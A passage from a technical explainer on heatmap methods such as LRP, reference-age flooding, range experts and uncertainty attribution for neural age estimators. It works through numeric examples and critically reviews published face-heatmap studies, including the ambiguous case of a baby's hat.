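20(2 − t) + 15(1 − t) − 5(1 − t) = 40

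so t = 1/3, and the scores are 20/3 = 6.67, 15/3 = 5 and −5/3 = −1.67. For a reference of 10, t is 1.5. The hairline and cheek features, with activations of 1, are then fully included, while the wrinkle feature contributes 1.5 of its 2 units. The scores are 30, 15 and −5.

The hairline's share of the explained difference is 50% when the reference age is 40 and 37.5% when it is 10. The share changes because flooding takes the same amount from strong and weak features. With a reference age of 40, wrinkles with an activation of 2 count no more than wrinkles with an activation of 1 would.

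The rationale is that large activations tend to represent coarse effects and small ones fine differences. In the auction, a small network can calculate the higher bid by adding half the sum of the bids to half their difference. The sum is 2,000 and the difference 200, so their scores relative to zero are 1,000 and 100. With a reference of 1,000, flooding gives each a score of 50, so the difference now scores as much as the sum instead of a tenth as much. But an age estimator may not store its coarse effects in large activations. If it spreads "adult face" over fifty weakly active features, flooding treats all fifty as fine detail.

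### Rewriting one ReLU as three

After flooding, the last layer needs the activation of each feature minus its reference. Write ρ for the ReLU and z for the feature's weighted input, so that its activation is ρ(z). LRP has no standard rule for a ReLU with a number subtracted from its output, but the following identity turns it into three ordinary ones when ã is zero or positive:

ρ(z) − ã = ρ(z − ã) + ρ(−z) − ρ(−z + ã)

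For the hairline feature with a reference age of 40, z is 1 and ã is 2/3. The right-hand side is 1/3 + 0 − 0, which matches the left. On a face where z is 0.5, the right-hand side is 0 + 0 − 1/6, which also matches. Restructuring therefore replaces every unit in the last hidden layer with three copies and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Since the reference activations depend on the photograph, the program repeats this for each photograph.

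LRP can now continue towards the pixels. Earlier, 0.6 of the hairline feature's activation came from a pale hat and 0.4 from the forehead, so LRP assigns 3 of the feature's 5 years to the hat and 2 to the forehead. This works only if LRP leaves out the new offset of −2/3. If LRP treated the offset as an input, the basic rule would return the original 9 years for the hat and 6 for the forehead, with −10 for the offset, and the choice of reference would not affect the pixel scores. Letzgus and colleagues avoid this by leaving biases out in these layers. Checking that the pixel scores add up to the estimate minus the reference may then require a copy of the network with its biases set to zero.

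### When the estimate is below the reference

Flooding needs a change to explain why the estimate is 50 and not 60. The same formula with a negative t would increase every activation, including that of smooth cheeks. The reference face would have smoother cheeks than the real one, and the cheeks would get a positive score in an explanation of why the person looks too young for 60.

The modified rule increases the activations of features with positive weights by t/4 and reduces those of the others by t, stopping at zero. The reference then has more signs of age and fewer signs of youth. Letzgus and colleagues chose the factor of one quarter by hand and do not derive it. It has a considerable effect in the example:

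| Rule, with a reference of 60 | Eye wrinkles | Pale hairline | Smooth cheeks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same formula, negative t | −6.67 | −5 | 1.67 | −10 |
| Modified, factor 1/4 | −3.64 | −2.73 | −3.64 | −10 |
| Modified, factor 1 | −5 | −3.75 | −1.25 | −10 |

Smooth cheeks account for 36% of the difference with a factor of one quarter and 12.5% with a factor of one.

A feature that raises the estimate can also have a negative score. The pale hairline does raise it, but now scores −2.73 because the reference has an even paler one. A hat that supplied 0.6 of that feature would be blue in the heatmap even though it made the person look older. Under the modified rule, no feature in the last hidden layer can have a positive score. Red can appear only in earlier layers, where LRP reverses the sign for inputs that worked against a feature. For example, a hat can turn red if it weakly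 supports a "white hair" feature that the rest of the photograph keeps inactive.

This version of the method is the relevant one for adults wrongly turned away by an age check, because their estimates are below the threshold.

### How well restructuring works

Letzgus and colleagues tested their methods on five small datasets with between 4 and 13 input features, few enough to calculate Shapley values. Three were artificial, including a version of the auction with eight bidders. The others concerned the progression of diabetes and house prices in Boston. They trained a network with 256 hidden units on each, explained its predictions relative to a low, a middle and a high reference, and measured the squared difference from the Shapley values. These were Shapley values for

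max(0, f(x) − reference)

which is zero whenever the model's output is below the reference.

Restructuring had over 22% lower error than rescaling the original LRP scores. The advantage ranged from about 15% on the auction data to 34% on one of the other artificial datasets. Retraining had 17% lower error than rescaling overall, although it was slightly better than restructuring in several comparisons on artificial data. Subtracting an equal part of the reference from every score performed so badly that the researchers left it out of their summary charts.

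The 50-year example shows where the advantage comes from. The scores below are for wrinkles, hairline and cheeks, in that order. The Shapley values treat a missing feature as having zero activation.

| Method | Reference of 40 | Reference of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | 8, 3, −1 | 32, 12, −4 |
| Flooding | 6.67, 5, −1.67 | 30, 15, −5 |
| Shapley values with clipping | 5.83, 5.83, −1.67 | 34.17, 9.17, −3.33 |

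Flooding is much nearer to the Shapley values than rescaling is when the reference is closer, but further from them when it is distant. The tests showed a similar tendency, with restructuring's advantage over rescaling at about 17% for the low reference and more than 25% for the middle one. Both flooding and the Shapley values give the hairline a larger share when the reference is closer, which rescaling can never do.

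These results support using restructuring for close references below the estimate, but they don't fully apply to faces. The tests included only predictions above the reference, so they don't cover the modified rule and its factor of one quarter. None of the datasets contained images. The advantage was also larger in networks with only 20 hidden units, which Letzgus and colleagues attribute to coarse effects being less scattered there. Their age estimator has 256 units in the corresponding layer.

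### Reference photographs and hidden references

Integrated gradients and Shapley values need a reference picture as well as a reference age, and many photographs have an estimated age of 40. Averaging over many of them makes the scores depend less on which one is chosen but takes longer. One can avoid searching for such photographs by keeping the black baseline image and clipping the output, which means explaining max(0, f(x) − 40) instead of the estimated age f(x). If the estimator returns 30 for the black image and 50 for the photograph, the clipped output goes from 0 to 10, and the scores add up to 10 years.

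LRP has no reference picture, but its rules imply a reference for each unit. According to Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, the basic rule in effect compares each unit with a state in which all its inputs are zero. The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 instead removes only the inputs that raised the unit and keeps those that lowered it, so the explanation leaves out evidence against the prediction. They recommend avoiding this setting when positive and negative contributions both matter, as in an age heatmap with red and blue.

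Letzgus and colleagues used this setting for the convolutional layers of their age estimator. Higgs and colleagues tested it on a three-input network that forecasts a simple chaotic system. Its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the gradient multiplied by the input, compared with 0.95 for the epsilon and gamma rules. They applied the setting to only one layer of a very small network, so the size of the effect on faces is unknown. Still, "compared with 40" only partly describes what a face heatmap measures. Higgs and colleagues add that there is still no theoretical basis for choosing LRP rules in regression.

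The hidden references also affect comparisons between methods. If LRP with a reference of 40 and integrated gradients with a black image give a hat different scores, they may be explaining the predicted age relative to different references.

### Splitting the prediction into ranges

Restructuring produces one explanation for one reference age. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024), in *XpertAI*, divide the whole prediction into ranges and explain each separately. They attach a set of "range experts" to the model's output. Each expert is a function that measures how much of the prediction falls within its range:

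z(m) = min(max(f(x) − m · τ, 0), τ), for m = 0, 1, 2 and so on

where τ is the width of a range. With a width of 38.5 years, a prediction of 85 splits at 38.5 and 77 into 38.5, 38.5 and 8. The three parts add up to 85, so the experts don't change the estimate.

To explain why the estimate is 85 and not 77, the user needs only the last expert's scores, which add up to 8 years. Adding the second expert's scores explains the 46.5 years above 38.5. The user can also weight the experts, for example to emphasise the top range without ignoring the middle one. If a method's scores for a sum of experts equal the sum of its scores for each expert, a program can calculate each expert's heatmap once and combine the heatmaps for any such question. But the reference age has to lie on the boundary of a range, so answering "why 85 and not 80?" requires narrower ranges.

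For Shapley values, the experts need nothing beyond the estimates. In the earlier example of overlapping cues, the estimate was 40 with neither cue visible, 50 with grey hair alone, 55 with wrinkles alone and 60 with both. Splitting the 20-year difference at 50 gives:

| Range | Grey hair | Wrinkles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 50 to 60 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |

Wrinkles or hair alone can bring the estimate to 50, so the two cues get equal credit for the range below 50. Above 50, wrinkles alone add 5 years and hair alone adds nothing, so hair's share of the credit falls to a quarter.

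Integrated gradients also work directly on the clipped outputs. The gradient of the top expert is zero until the age estimate for the blended picture rises above 77, so only the last part of the path from the baseline to the photograph contributes to the attribution.

LRP needs an extra step because each expert's only input is the finished age estimate. Passing the top expert's 8 years back through that single number would divide them in the same proportions as the full 85. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon therefore train a substitute for each expert that works from the last hidden features. The substitute must match the model within the expert's range. Outside that range, it only has to be on the correct side, so a face estimated at 30 must not produce a positive output from the substitute for the expert covering 77 and above.

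This brings back some of the risk of retraining, although the layers below stay the same. An overfitted substitute could give the right number of years for the wrong reasons. The researchers reduce the risk by randomly switching off hidden features during training, so the substitute must also match the model on incomplete inputs. They also recommend using the simplest substitute that fits.

The researchers tested whether the scores became more faithful, meaning that they better match what the model does when its input changes. They replaced input features in order of their scores, using values from examples whose output was near the reference, and measured how far the model's output departed from a straight line. On five datasets, range experts improved this measure by 2.5% to 50.7% for LRP and by 1.9% to 10.6% for integrated gradients. The largest gain was on images of handwritten digits,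 where LRP improved with three, five, six and nine experts, even when the boundaries did not match the changes from one digit to the next.

A test on a wind turbine model is informative because the researchers knew the right answer, having added power losses to the data from a turbine that did not quite face the wind. Ordinary LRP systematically assigned too large a loss to the misalignment, and range experts came closer to the true amount. This supports reading the scores in the unit of the prediction, which matters for any claim that a hat added some number of years. But XpertAI compares range experts with ordinary LRP, so it doesn't show whether they are better than flooding. The paper also includes a test on faces above 77.

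Range experts also have trouble with estimates below the reference. If a service estimates an adult's age at 16, the expert for the years just above 18 outputs zero, so its scores must add up to zero.

### Explaining why the model is uncertain

None of these methods shows why an estimate is unreliable. Two faces can both have an estimate of 50, one with a typical error of 3 years and the other with 10. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Uncertainty using Variance Feature Attribution*, explain the expected error instead of the age. They add a second output to the network, the variance σ², and train both outputs with a loss that for each photograph is, up to a constant factor,

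log σ² + (true age − estimate)² / σ²

The first term penalises a large variance whatever the error, and the second penalises a small variance when the error is large. If a group of similar faces has an average squared error of 36, the best variance for them is 36, or a typical error of 6 years. Any heatmap method can then explain the second output, the variance. If the method's scores add up to the output, they are in squared years.

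Iversen and colleagues added this output to a version of MiVOLO that uses only the face, and made heatmaps with a method related to Grad-CAM. The maps mostly highlighted the areas around the eyes, mouth, nose and forehead, especially when people were laughing or frowning. They suggest that the model may confuse these expressions with wrinkles caused by age. This is plausible, but their evidence comes only from looking at heatmaps, and they did not test whether removing a smile reduced the variance.

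The stronger evidence comes from artificial data. In one test, 5 of 75 features controlled the amount of noise, and the method ranked those five highest. In a broader 2025 benchmark, Iversen, Witzke and colleagues measured how many of the five the method found for individual examples (*Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*). When the noise followed a complex pattern, the method found 70% of them on average using Shapley values but only 41% using LRP. An uncertainty heatmap for a single face may therefore miss much of what drives the uncertainty, depending on how it was computed.

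The variance output also covers only aleatoric uncertainty, the variation that remains however much data one collects. If a hat makes an estimate unreliable because few training photographs contained hats, the uncertainty is epistemic, and more data could reduce it. One way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks and see how much their estimates differ. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) does this and finds that pairs of features dominate the explanation of the uncertainty, unlike in ordinary heatmaps.

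Pairs matter because differences in two features' scores can cancel. Suppose one network assigns 9 years to a hat and 3 to the hair, while another assigns 3 to the hat and 9 to the hair. Each feature's score has a variance of 9 years² between the networks, but both networks return the same estimate. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) uses a simpler definition of uncertainty attribution that keeps each feature's own variance and leaves out the pairs. That definition would give the hat and hair a combined uncertainty of 18 years², even though the two networks' estimates agree exactly.

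## Reading single heatmaps: the eyes, the hairline and a baby's hat

Researchers made heatmaps for age models several years before Letzgus and colleagues proposed a way to set the reference age. Three studies, published in 2016, 2017 and 2021, applied LRP to faces of different ages and described what the maps showed. Together they print age heatmaps for about ten faces. Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek co-wrote all three, and none of the studies checks its age maps with a second heatmap method. Where the studies agree, LRP may therefore be part of the reason.

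### Eyelids, a wrinkle and an earlobe

The earliest of these maps were a by-product of an attempt to predict how people would rate a face for attractiveness, happiness, confidence and intelligence. In *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network*, Arbabzadah, Montavon and colleagues (2016) had ratings for 2,222 photographs, too few to train a large network from scratch. So they retrained two existing networks on the ratings, one that sorted faces into age groups and one that sorted them by sex. They used LRP, with α = 2 and β = 1 in the convention used here, to see which parts of a face the networks responded to.

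They discuss the age maps of two old people. They point out the upper eye bags on both faces, a wrinkle near the eye and the right earlobe on the first, and sagging eyelids on the second. They call sagging eyelids the dominant sign of advanced age. Grey hair was relevant in places but not always the most relevant feature, and they consider wrinkles more reliable.

This fits the older suggestion that the skin around the eyes is the most informative part of an ageing face. But each photograph shows the face in an oval inside a white frame, which removes the background and probably much of the hair. The crop may explain why grey hair played only a modest role, and the maps provide no evidence about hats.

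Levi and Hassner had trained the age network on everyday photographs without white frames, so these images also differed from its training data. Even on everyday photographs, their design put only 50.7% of faces in the correct age group out of eight, according to Lapuschkin and colleagues. Because the network outputs age groups, LRP divides up the score for a group, so nobody can convert the red on an eyelid into years.

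When a heatmap highlights the earlobe, the reader has to guess which feature there affected the predicted age. A long lobe is a reasonable guess, because ears become relatively larger in old age. But an earring would be in the same place, and the border between the skin and the white frame might be too.

Arbabzadah and colleagues tested their reading of the happiness maps by painting over the mouth or the eyes in skin colour, which avoids the hard edges of a black square. The happiness score fell much only when they covered the mouth, and it sometimes rose when they covered the eyes. They report no such test for age, so only the maps support the finding about eyelids.

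### Background, clothing and stretched children

Most image networks start with weights learned from another collection of images, in a step called pretraining, and the new training adjusts those weights. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied how the choice of pretraining collection affects an age classifier. They used the Adience collection, which has 26,580 photographs of 2,284 people in eight age groups, from 0–2 to 60 and over. The photographs vary widely in pose, light and quality.

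One of their VGG-16 networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos of everyday objects and animals. Another started from weights trained on ImageNet and then on IMDb-Wiki to predict age in 101 categories. Both networks then trained on Adience. The table shows the percentage of faces that each network put in the right age group and, in brackets, the percentage it put in the right or a neighbouring group.

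| Alignment of the Adience training faces | ImageNet only | ImageNet, then IMDb-Wiki |
|---|---|---|
| In-plane | 53.6% (88.2%) | 59.7% (94.2%) |
| Mixed | 56.5% (90.0%) | 62.8% (95.8%) |

In-plane alignment moves the facial features towards fixed positions. The mixed set adds a second copy of each photograph that is only rotated until the face is level. With either alignment, pretraining on faces added about six percentage points and at least halved the number of errors of two groups or more.

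The researchers then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network on about five faces. Networks pretrained on faces concentrated the relevance more on the facial features, while those pretrained on ImageNet alone placed more of it on the background and clothing. This is the clearest published sign that an age model's use of clothing depends on its training. However, the comparison was made by eye, and the study does not add up the relevance inside and outside the face.

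The accuracies come from the whole test set and are much stronger evidence, but they don't show that clothing caused the extra errors. IMDb-Wiki added half a million pictures, all of them faces labelled with ages. The number of pictures, the faces or the age labels could each have helped. The results for sex suggest that the age labels mattered. The network with ImageNet weights predicted sex slightly better than the one pretrained on faces, at 92.0% against 90.5% with in-plane alignment and 92.6% against 92.2% with the mixed set. If pretraining on many faces were enough, it should have helped with sex as well.

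Lapuschkin and colleagues also found that in-plane alignment made small children look older, because it fitted faces to adult proportions and tended to stretch them vertically. Their paper shows five faces from the 0–2 group that the classifier got right after simple rotation but placed at least one group too high after in-plane alignment. GoogLeNet, another convolutional network in the comparison, put one of these children in the 8–13 group. The photographs were the same, but the researchers trained a separate network for each alignment, so the stretching may not explain the whole difference.

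A longer face is a plausible cue for an older child, but a heatmap would be a poor way to find this fault. Stretching affects the whole face, so the red could fall on the eyes, nose and mouth and look reasonable. The researchers found the fault by comparing predictions. They also tested networks on faces with an alignment not used in training. The accuracy of a GoogLeNet trained from scratch on in-plane faces fell from 54.3% to 44.6% when the test faces were only rotated.

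In both early studies, the eyes also stand out in heatmaps for tasks other than age estimation. In the sex classifiers of Lapuschkin and colleagues, the hairline and eyes were the main evidence that a face was female. In the attractiveness maps of Arbabzadah and colleagues, a lot of the relevance fell on the eyes. These regions may be informative for all these tasks, or LRP may assign more relevance to areas with strong contrast and fine detail. Red around the eyes is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned about ageing in particular.

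Papers on new age estimators still draw that conclusion. *LRA-GNN* (2025) compares its network's attention heatmaps with those of a simpler baseline. The network's maps cover a larger area, pick out the eyes, mouth and nose better, and respond more to some wrinkles. The paper concludes that this "proves that our network can capture more useful information". A larger highlighted area doesn't prove that, and a network trained to recognise faces or moods might well highlight the same features.

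### Nine maps of three faces

Unlike the earlier two studies, the 2021 study by Letzgus and colleagues explains an age in years and varies the reference age. It used about 20,000 aligned face photographs labelled with age, with more young people than old. The age estimator, a VGG-16 followed by two dense layers, started from ImageNet weights. The report of the experiment mentions no pretraining on faces, so the estimator started out like the Adience network whose maps showed more background and clothing.

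The researchers picked three faces from the test set, aged 1, 50 and 96, each fairly close to one of the reference ages of 10, 40 and 80. Explaining each face against each reference gave a grid of nine maps. The scores in a map add up approximately to the estimate minus the reference age. If every estimate equalled the true age, the totals in years would be:

| Age of the person | Reference 10 | Reference 40 | Reference 80 |
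|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | +86 | +56 | +16 |
| 50 | +40 | +10 | −30 |
| 1 | −9 | −39 | −79 |

The published grid has the same pattern, from strong red for the oldest face compared with age 10 to strong blue for the baby compared with age 80. Much of the visible difference in colour between maps therefore comes from arithmetic, and the informative part is where the colour appears within each map.

For the 96-year-old, every facial feature was red against a reference age of 10. As the reference age rose, the maps showed more difference between features, and against 80, mainly the area around the eyes made the person look older. This agrees with the two old faces from 2016, though it concerns only what makes this person look older than 80. The row also uses the standard form of flooding, which the researchers had tested against Shapley values on small datasets.

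The map for the 50-year-old man, against a reference age of 40, had no strongly positive or negative scores on the face. Letzgus and colleagues take this to mean that he has no features that are particularly atypical for his age group. But the map could also be pale because the model's estimate was close to 40. The scores add up to the difference between the estimate and the reference, which was at most about 10 years if the model did not overestimate his age, and less if it underestimated it, as many age estimators do with older faces. If the model estimated his age as 43, the scores would add up to only 3 years, and the map would be pale whatever his face looked like. Without the estimate and the colour scale, readers can't tell these two explanations apart.

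The model mainly used the region around the eyes to place the baby below age 10. The same region counted towards old age on the oldest face, so the cue can hardly be the same. It could be heavy lids or wrinkles on the oldest face, and smooth skin or eyes that are large for the face on the baby. Summarising both maps as "the model looks at the eyes" would leave out the cue and whether it pointed to old age or youth.

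The researchers also trained a classifier to separate people over 50 from the rest, and made a heatmap of its decision for each face. They argue that such maps can't show the finer distinctions, because the classifier only compares people over 50 with everyone else. That is true of this classifier, but a set of classifiers with different age thresholds would have been a fairer comparison.

### The hat

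Letzgus and colleagues say that the baby's maps against reference ages 40 and 80 can't be interpreted in as much detail as the map against 10. They do observe that the hairline and hat area becomes more important as the reference age rises.

They suggest that headwear is irrelevant when the comparison is with a child of 10, because the model then relies mainly on the young facial features. When the comparison is with older ages, the model seems to have associated the hat with greater age, "which could be due to the hat resembling white hair". They present this as an example of what a choice of reference ages can reveal and do not claim to have established it.

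The only evidence is a single baby wearing a hat. The researchers do not report trying to remove the hat, recolour it or put it on somebody else, so no measurement shows that it changed the estimate. They also do not say how many years the hat area contributed, although the scores are in years and would have been easy to add up. The estimate stayed below 10, so at most the hat raised it somewhat while stronger evidence from the face kept it low.

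The description is also imprecise about the region, since "hairline/hat-area" could include the fabric, the brim, the top of the forehead and any visible hair. Concluding that the model associates hats with old age assumes that the heatmap highlighted the hat rather than the forehead or hair.

### Other explanations for the hat

If the white-hair explanation is right, the network has learned sensibly that white hair goes with age, but wrongly applies that cue to a pale hat sitting where white hair would be. A hat would then distort the age estimate only when its colour and texture are close enough to those of hair. The 2016 maps offer little support for this explanation, since grey hair had an uneven role in them, but they came from a different network and a much tighter crop.

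Alternatively, the network may add years for any headwear, which would make the hat a spurious cue. ImageNet's categories include bonnets, shower caps and cowboy hats, so a network with ImageNet weights probably has features that respond to headwear before it is trained on age. Whether training then links those features to a higher age depends on who wears hats in the 20,000 photographs, which Letzgus and colleagues don't report. Babies often wear hats in family pictures, and if they do in this collection, training would tend to make a hat lower the estimate. Counting the hats in each age group would be a simple first check.

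The hat may also matter because of what it covers. In young children, age shows mainly in the shape of the head, and a high, rounded forehead is a sign of infancy. A hat that hides the forehead removes evidence of youth without adding evidence of age. If so, a thick fringe or a parent's hand would have the same effect, and the hat's colour would hardly matter.

It's also possible that the network responds to any bright patch near the top of the picture, so a white pillow or a sunlit wall would have the same effect as a hat. This is hard to distinguish from the white-hair explanation using a single photograph, because white hair is also a bright patch near the top. The network could also be responding to the border between a pale hat and darker skin, since convolutional filters often respond strongly to edges.

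These explanations lead to different predictions about how recolouring, removing or replacing the hat would change the estimate, and only such edits can decide between them. More than one explanation may be true, since a white hat could both resemble white hair and hide the forehead.

### A red hat with no effect on the estimate

The remaining possibility is that the method itself causes the hat's growing importance. All three of the baby's maps explain an estimate below the reference age, so they depend on the modified flooding rule, as does the map for the 50-year-old man against a reference age of 80. The tests on small datasets did not cover that rule.

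To see what can go wrong, suppose a network's last hidden layer has two features, "long face" and "white hair", and each adds 20 years per unit of activation. For a photograph of a baby in a pale hat, the long-face feature has an activation of 0.05. The white-hair feature receives 0.3 from the hat and −0.8 from the rest of the photograph. These sum to −0.5, so the ReLU sets the feature to zero, and the estimated age is 1 year.

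In this network, the hat has no effect on the estimate. Without the hat's 0.3, the sum would be −0.8, the feature would still be zero and the estimate would still be 1.

For a reference age of 10, the modified rule raises both activations by the same amount u, chosen so that

20(0.05 + u) + 20u = 10

This gives u = 0.225, so each feature has a score of −4.5 years. LRP divides the white-hair feature's −4.5 years in proportion to the inputs. The hat supplied 0.3 of a total of −0.5, a share of −0.6, and receives +2.7 years. The rest of the photograph receives −7.2. Repeating the calculation for the other reference ages gives:

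| Reference age | Long face | White hair: from the hat | White hair: from the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4.5 | +2.7 | −7.2 | −9 |
| 40 | −19.5 | +11.7 | −31.2 | −39 |
| 80 | −39.5 | +23.7 | −63.2 | −79 |

The hat is red in each map and becomes redder as the reference age rises, which resembles the published observation. With a reference age of 80, LRP assigns it almost 24 years, yet removing it would not change the predicted age. The hat's share of the total is the same in every row, so its score grows only because LRP divides a larger difference. The growth gives no new information about how the network treats hats.

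The red is still informative. On an older face, where the white-hair feature is already active, the same hat would add 0.3 × 20 = 6 years. A map like this can reveal that the network has connected pale hats with white hair, even though the connection doesn't affect this baby's estimate. If something similar happened in the real experiment, the white-hair explanation could be correct even if editing the baby's photograph had no effect. Trying the hat on adults would be a better test.

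Blue would be no easier to interpret, because the modified rule can also turn a hat blue when the hat raised the estimate, as in the 50-year example. Neither colour on the hat in the baby's maps shows whether the hat made the child look older or younger.

If a network uses signs of youth, such as smooth cheeks, as well as signs of age, the way the years are divided between them also depends on the rule's factor of one quarter. Once the rule has reduced the signs of youth to zero, it attributes all the remaining years to the signs of age. With a distant reference such as 80, the hair area could gain importance for this reason alone. Repeating the baby's maps with several values of the factor would show how much the hat's importance depends on it.

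A different heatmap method might also have highlighted other regions instead of the hat. For the bachelor's thesis *Explanation methods for regression tasks*, Boers trained an age estimator on 33,432 photographs of people aged 20 to 50 and explained its estimates with three methods. In one printed example, the model estimated a 23-year-old's age as 18. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values, highlighted the shoulder. Integrated gradients highlighted the face and part of the background. LIME, which fits a simple model to the estimates for altered copies of the photograph, highlighted the hair and jawline.

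Each of these maps, seen alone, would suggest a different cue. Boers could not establish which method was best, since one numerical test favoured guided backpropagation, another favoured LIME, and people in a survey preferred integrated gradients, though not significantly. The age estimator was poor and estimated a 35-year-old's age as 96, so the three methods might agree better on a more accurate model. But the example shows that a cue found with one method on one face needs other evidence to support it.

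In *XpertAI*, three of the researchers, Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, later used the same kind of data and the same network design. They averaged heatmaps over many people with estimated ages above 77, then altered the eyes and mouths in the photographs to check what the averages suggested. They did not examine hats or hair, so the baby's hat is still a single observation.

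## From single heatmaps to a claim about facial regions

Writers can easily turn a few heatmaps into a rule about people in general. The face heatmaps by Letzgus and colleagues show one infant, one adult and one senior. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Aging Clock Models* (Kalyakulina, Yusipov and colleagues, 2023) cites them as confirmation that the eyes are important for estimating the age of infants, the central part of the face for adults, and the whole face for seniors.

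To support a claim such as "the model relies on the eyes", researchers have to combine heatmap scores from many faces. They must decide which pixels belong to the eyes, how to compare a small region with a large one, and which faces to include in the average. Each decision can change which region ranks highest.

### Aligning faces and marking regions

Before averaging heatmaps pixel by pixel, researchers have to align the faces. *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition* (Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that would also work for age. A program finds 68 landmarks on the face, adds 21 along the top edge and in the corners of the picture, and joins them all into triangles. It then stretches each triangle, and the heatmap with it, to fit a standard face. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) keeps this procedure but makes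 the individual maps from gradients instead of LIME, because LIME typically needs more than 1,000 runs per image.

The alignment is weakest at the top of the head because the 68 landmarks go no higher than the eyebrows. Nothing fixes the position of the hairline, so one person's fringe can line up with another's forehead. John and colleagues instead project the scores onto a three-dimensional face surface, which gave better average maps than landmark alignment in their tests. But the surface has no points on a hat or loose hair, so neither gets its own score.

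Another option is to leave the heatmap as it is and use a face-parsing model, a network that labels each pixel as skin, nose, hair and so on. *FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) uses 19 regions, including hair, hats, glasses and earrings. Adding up the heatmap scores in each region makes alignment unnecessary, but the parser makes mistakes too. It might label a pale hat as hair, the same confusion Letzgus and colleagues suspected in their age estimator, so somebody should check the hat regions by eye.

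A face parser normally applies the label "eye" only to the opening between the lids and counts crow's feet and eye bags as skin. *Periocular Soft Biometrics* (2026), a survey of research on estimating age, gender and ethnicity from the eye area, concludes that the cues extend beyond the iris and are strongly present in the surrounding region. Studies of age estimation should therefore include a margin of skin in the eye region and report its width.

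### Adding up the scores in a region

Suppose the wrinkles beside a woman's eyes add 6 years to her estimated age, her smooth eyelids take off 4, and her cheeks add 3. The signed sum is +2 years for the eye region and +3 for the cheeks, but the sum of absolute values is 10 for the eye region and 3 for the cheeks. Both sums are worth reporting, because the signed sum measures how far a region moved the estimate overall, while the absolute sum measures the total size of its contributions in either direction. Random errors in the pixel scores tend to cancel in a signed sum but accumulate in an absolute one, which can make a noisy region look important.

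Each region's percentage share only makes sense when calculated from the absolute values of the scores. With signed scores of +12 years for the eyes and −2 for the skin, their shares of the 10-year total would be 120% and −20%.

Regions also differ in size, and dividing a region's share of the absolute relevance by its share of the pixels corrects for this. A result of 1 means that the region has exactly the relevance its size would suggest. Suppose the eyes cover 4% of the pixels and hold 20% of the relevance, while the skin covers 50% of the pixels and holds 50%. The result is 5 for the eyes and 1 for the skin, so the eyes have five times as much relevance per pixel, although the skin has two and a half times as much in total.

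| Region | Share of pixels | Share of relevance | Relevance ÷ pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes only | 4% | 20% | 5.0 |
| All skin | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Everything else | 46% | 30% | 0.7 |
| Eyes with a margin of skin | 12% | 40% | 3.3 |
| Remaining skin | 42% | 30% | 0.7 |

The last two rows describe the same heatmap, but with a strip around the eyes, containing 8% of the pixels and 20% of the relevance, now counted as part of the eyes. The eyes now lead in total relevance as well as relevance per pixel, although their lead over an average pixel is smaller. Whether the eyes or the skin "matter most" can therefore depend on the boundary chosen for the eye region.

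Sarridis and colleagues correct for area by averaging the heatmap within each region:

score of region r = sum of heatmap values in r / number of pixels in r

This measures relevance per pixel, so it can't show that a large region contributes more in total. It can also overrate a small region next to an important one, because Grad-CAM's coarse heatmap cells extend across several regions. An earring can therefore pick up the score of the cheek behind it. The researchers suggest enlarging the photographs, for example to 512 × 512 pixels, so that each cell covers less of the face.

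The area of a facial region also affected how much it stood out in the maps of John and colleagues. Their program covers small patches around points on the face surface and adds up the resulting scores for each pixel. Fewer of these points lie on the nose than on the sides of the face, and the nose stood out only after they divided each pixel's total by the number of patches that included it.

### Averaging over people

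Averaging the heatmaps directly gives more weight to faces whose estimated age is further from the reference age. With a reference age of 40, the contributions of all regions add up to 40 years for a face estimated at 80 but only 2 years for a face estimated at 42, so the older face has twenty times the weight. Scaling all the maps to the same total removes this difference, but the values are then no longer in years. If the collection has many photographs of the same people, it is better to average within each person first, because a few celebrities can otherwise dominate the result.

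Signed scores can also cancel between people. If the eyes add 6 years to old faces and take 6 years off young ones, the eyes' average score over equal numbers of both is zero, even though the model uses the eyes on every face.

Averaging can also hide a hat simply because few people wear one. Suppose 20 people out of 1,000 wear hats and each hat adds 9 years to the predicted age, while the nose adds 1 year for every face. Averaged over everyone, the hat contributes 20 × 9 / 1,000 = 0.18 years, less than a fifth of the nose's contribution, even though it contributes nine times as much as the nose among people who wear hats.

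Sarridis and colleagues avoid this by averaging each region's score only over the photographs that contain the region. The average for hats then comes from few people. If the scores of the 20 hat wearers have a standard deviation of 6 years, the standard error of their mean is about 1.3 years. The formula also gives a photograph with five pixels mislabelled as a hat the same weight as one with a real hat, so a minimum region size is advisable. The most useful report gives the number of wearers, the average among them and the average over everyone.

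An average heatmap can be stable and still miss a cue. John and colleagues found that their average map for face recognition was practically unchanged after 1,000 images, and took this as a sign that such networks consistently rely on a few features. In the example above, adding more photographs wouldn't change the average either, because the proportion of hats would stay the same. Clustering similar heatmaps might keep the hat heatmaps together. Sarridis and colleagues object that clustering gives several explanations instead of one, but that is an advantage when a cue is rare.

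To help people identify the cues, Sarridis and colleagues cut each photograph into small squares and display the squares with the highest scores in each region. For the hat region, these squares could show whether the high scores come from pale hats. But if most hats in the collection are pale, the top squares will be pale too, so a random sample of hat squares is needed for comparison.

Sometimes the highlighted region suggests a cue that researchers can test. John and colleagues averaged the heatmaps for a gender classifier and found that the corners of the eyes stood out, which they had not expected. They suspected eye make-up and tried a few photographs of people with and without it. In every case, make-up lowered the classifier's confidence that a man was male, and it sometimes changed the predicted gender.

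An average should also come with a measure of spread and separate results for age groups, sexes and skin tones. Skin tone matters because a high score for "skin" may come from its colour rather than from wrinkles. When Sarridis and colleagues trained a gender classifier on photographs in which gender and race almost always went together, the skin region stood out, and its highest-scoring squares mostly showed dark skin.

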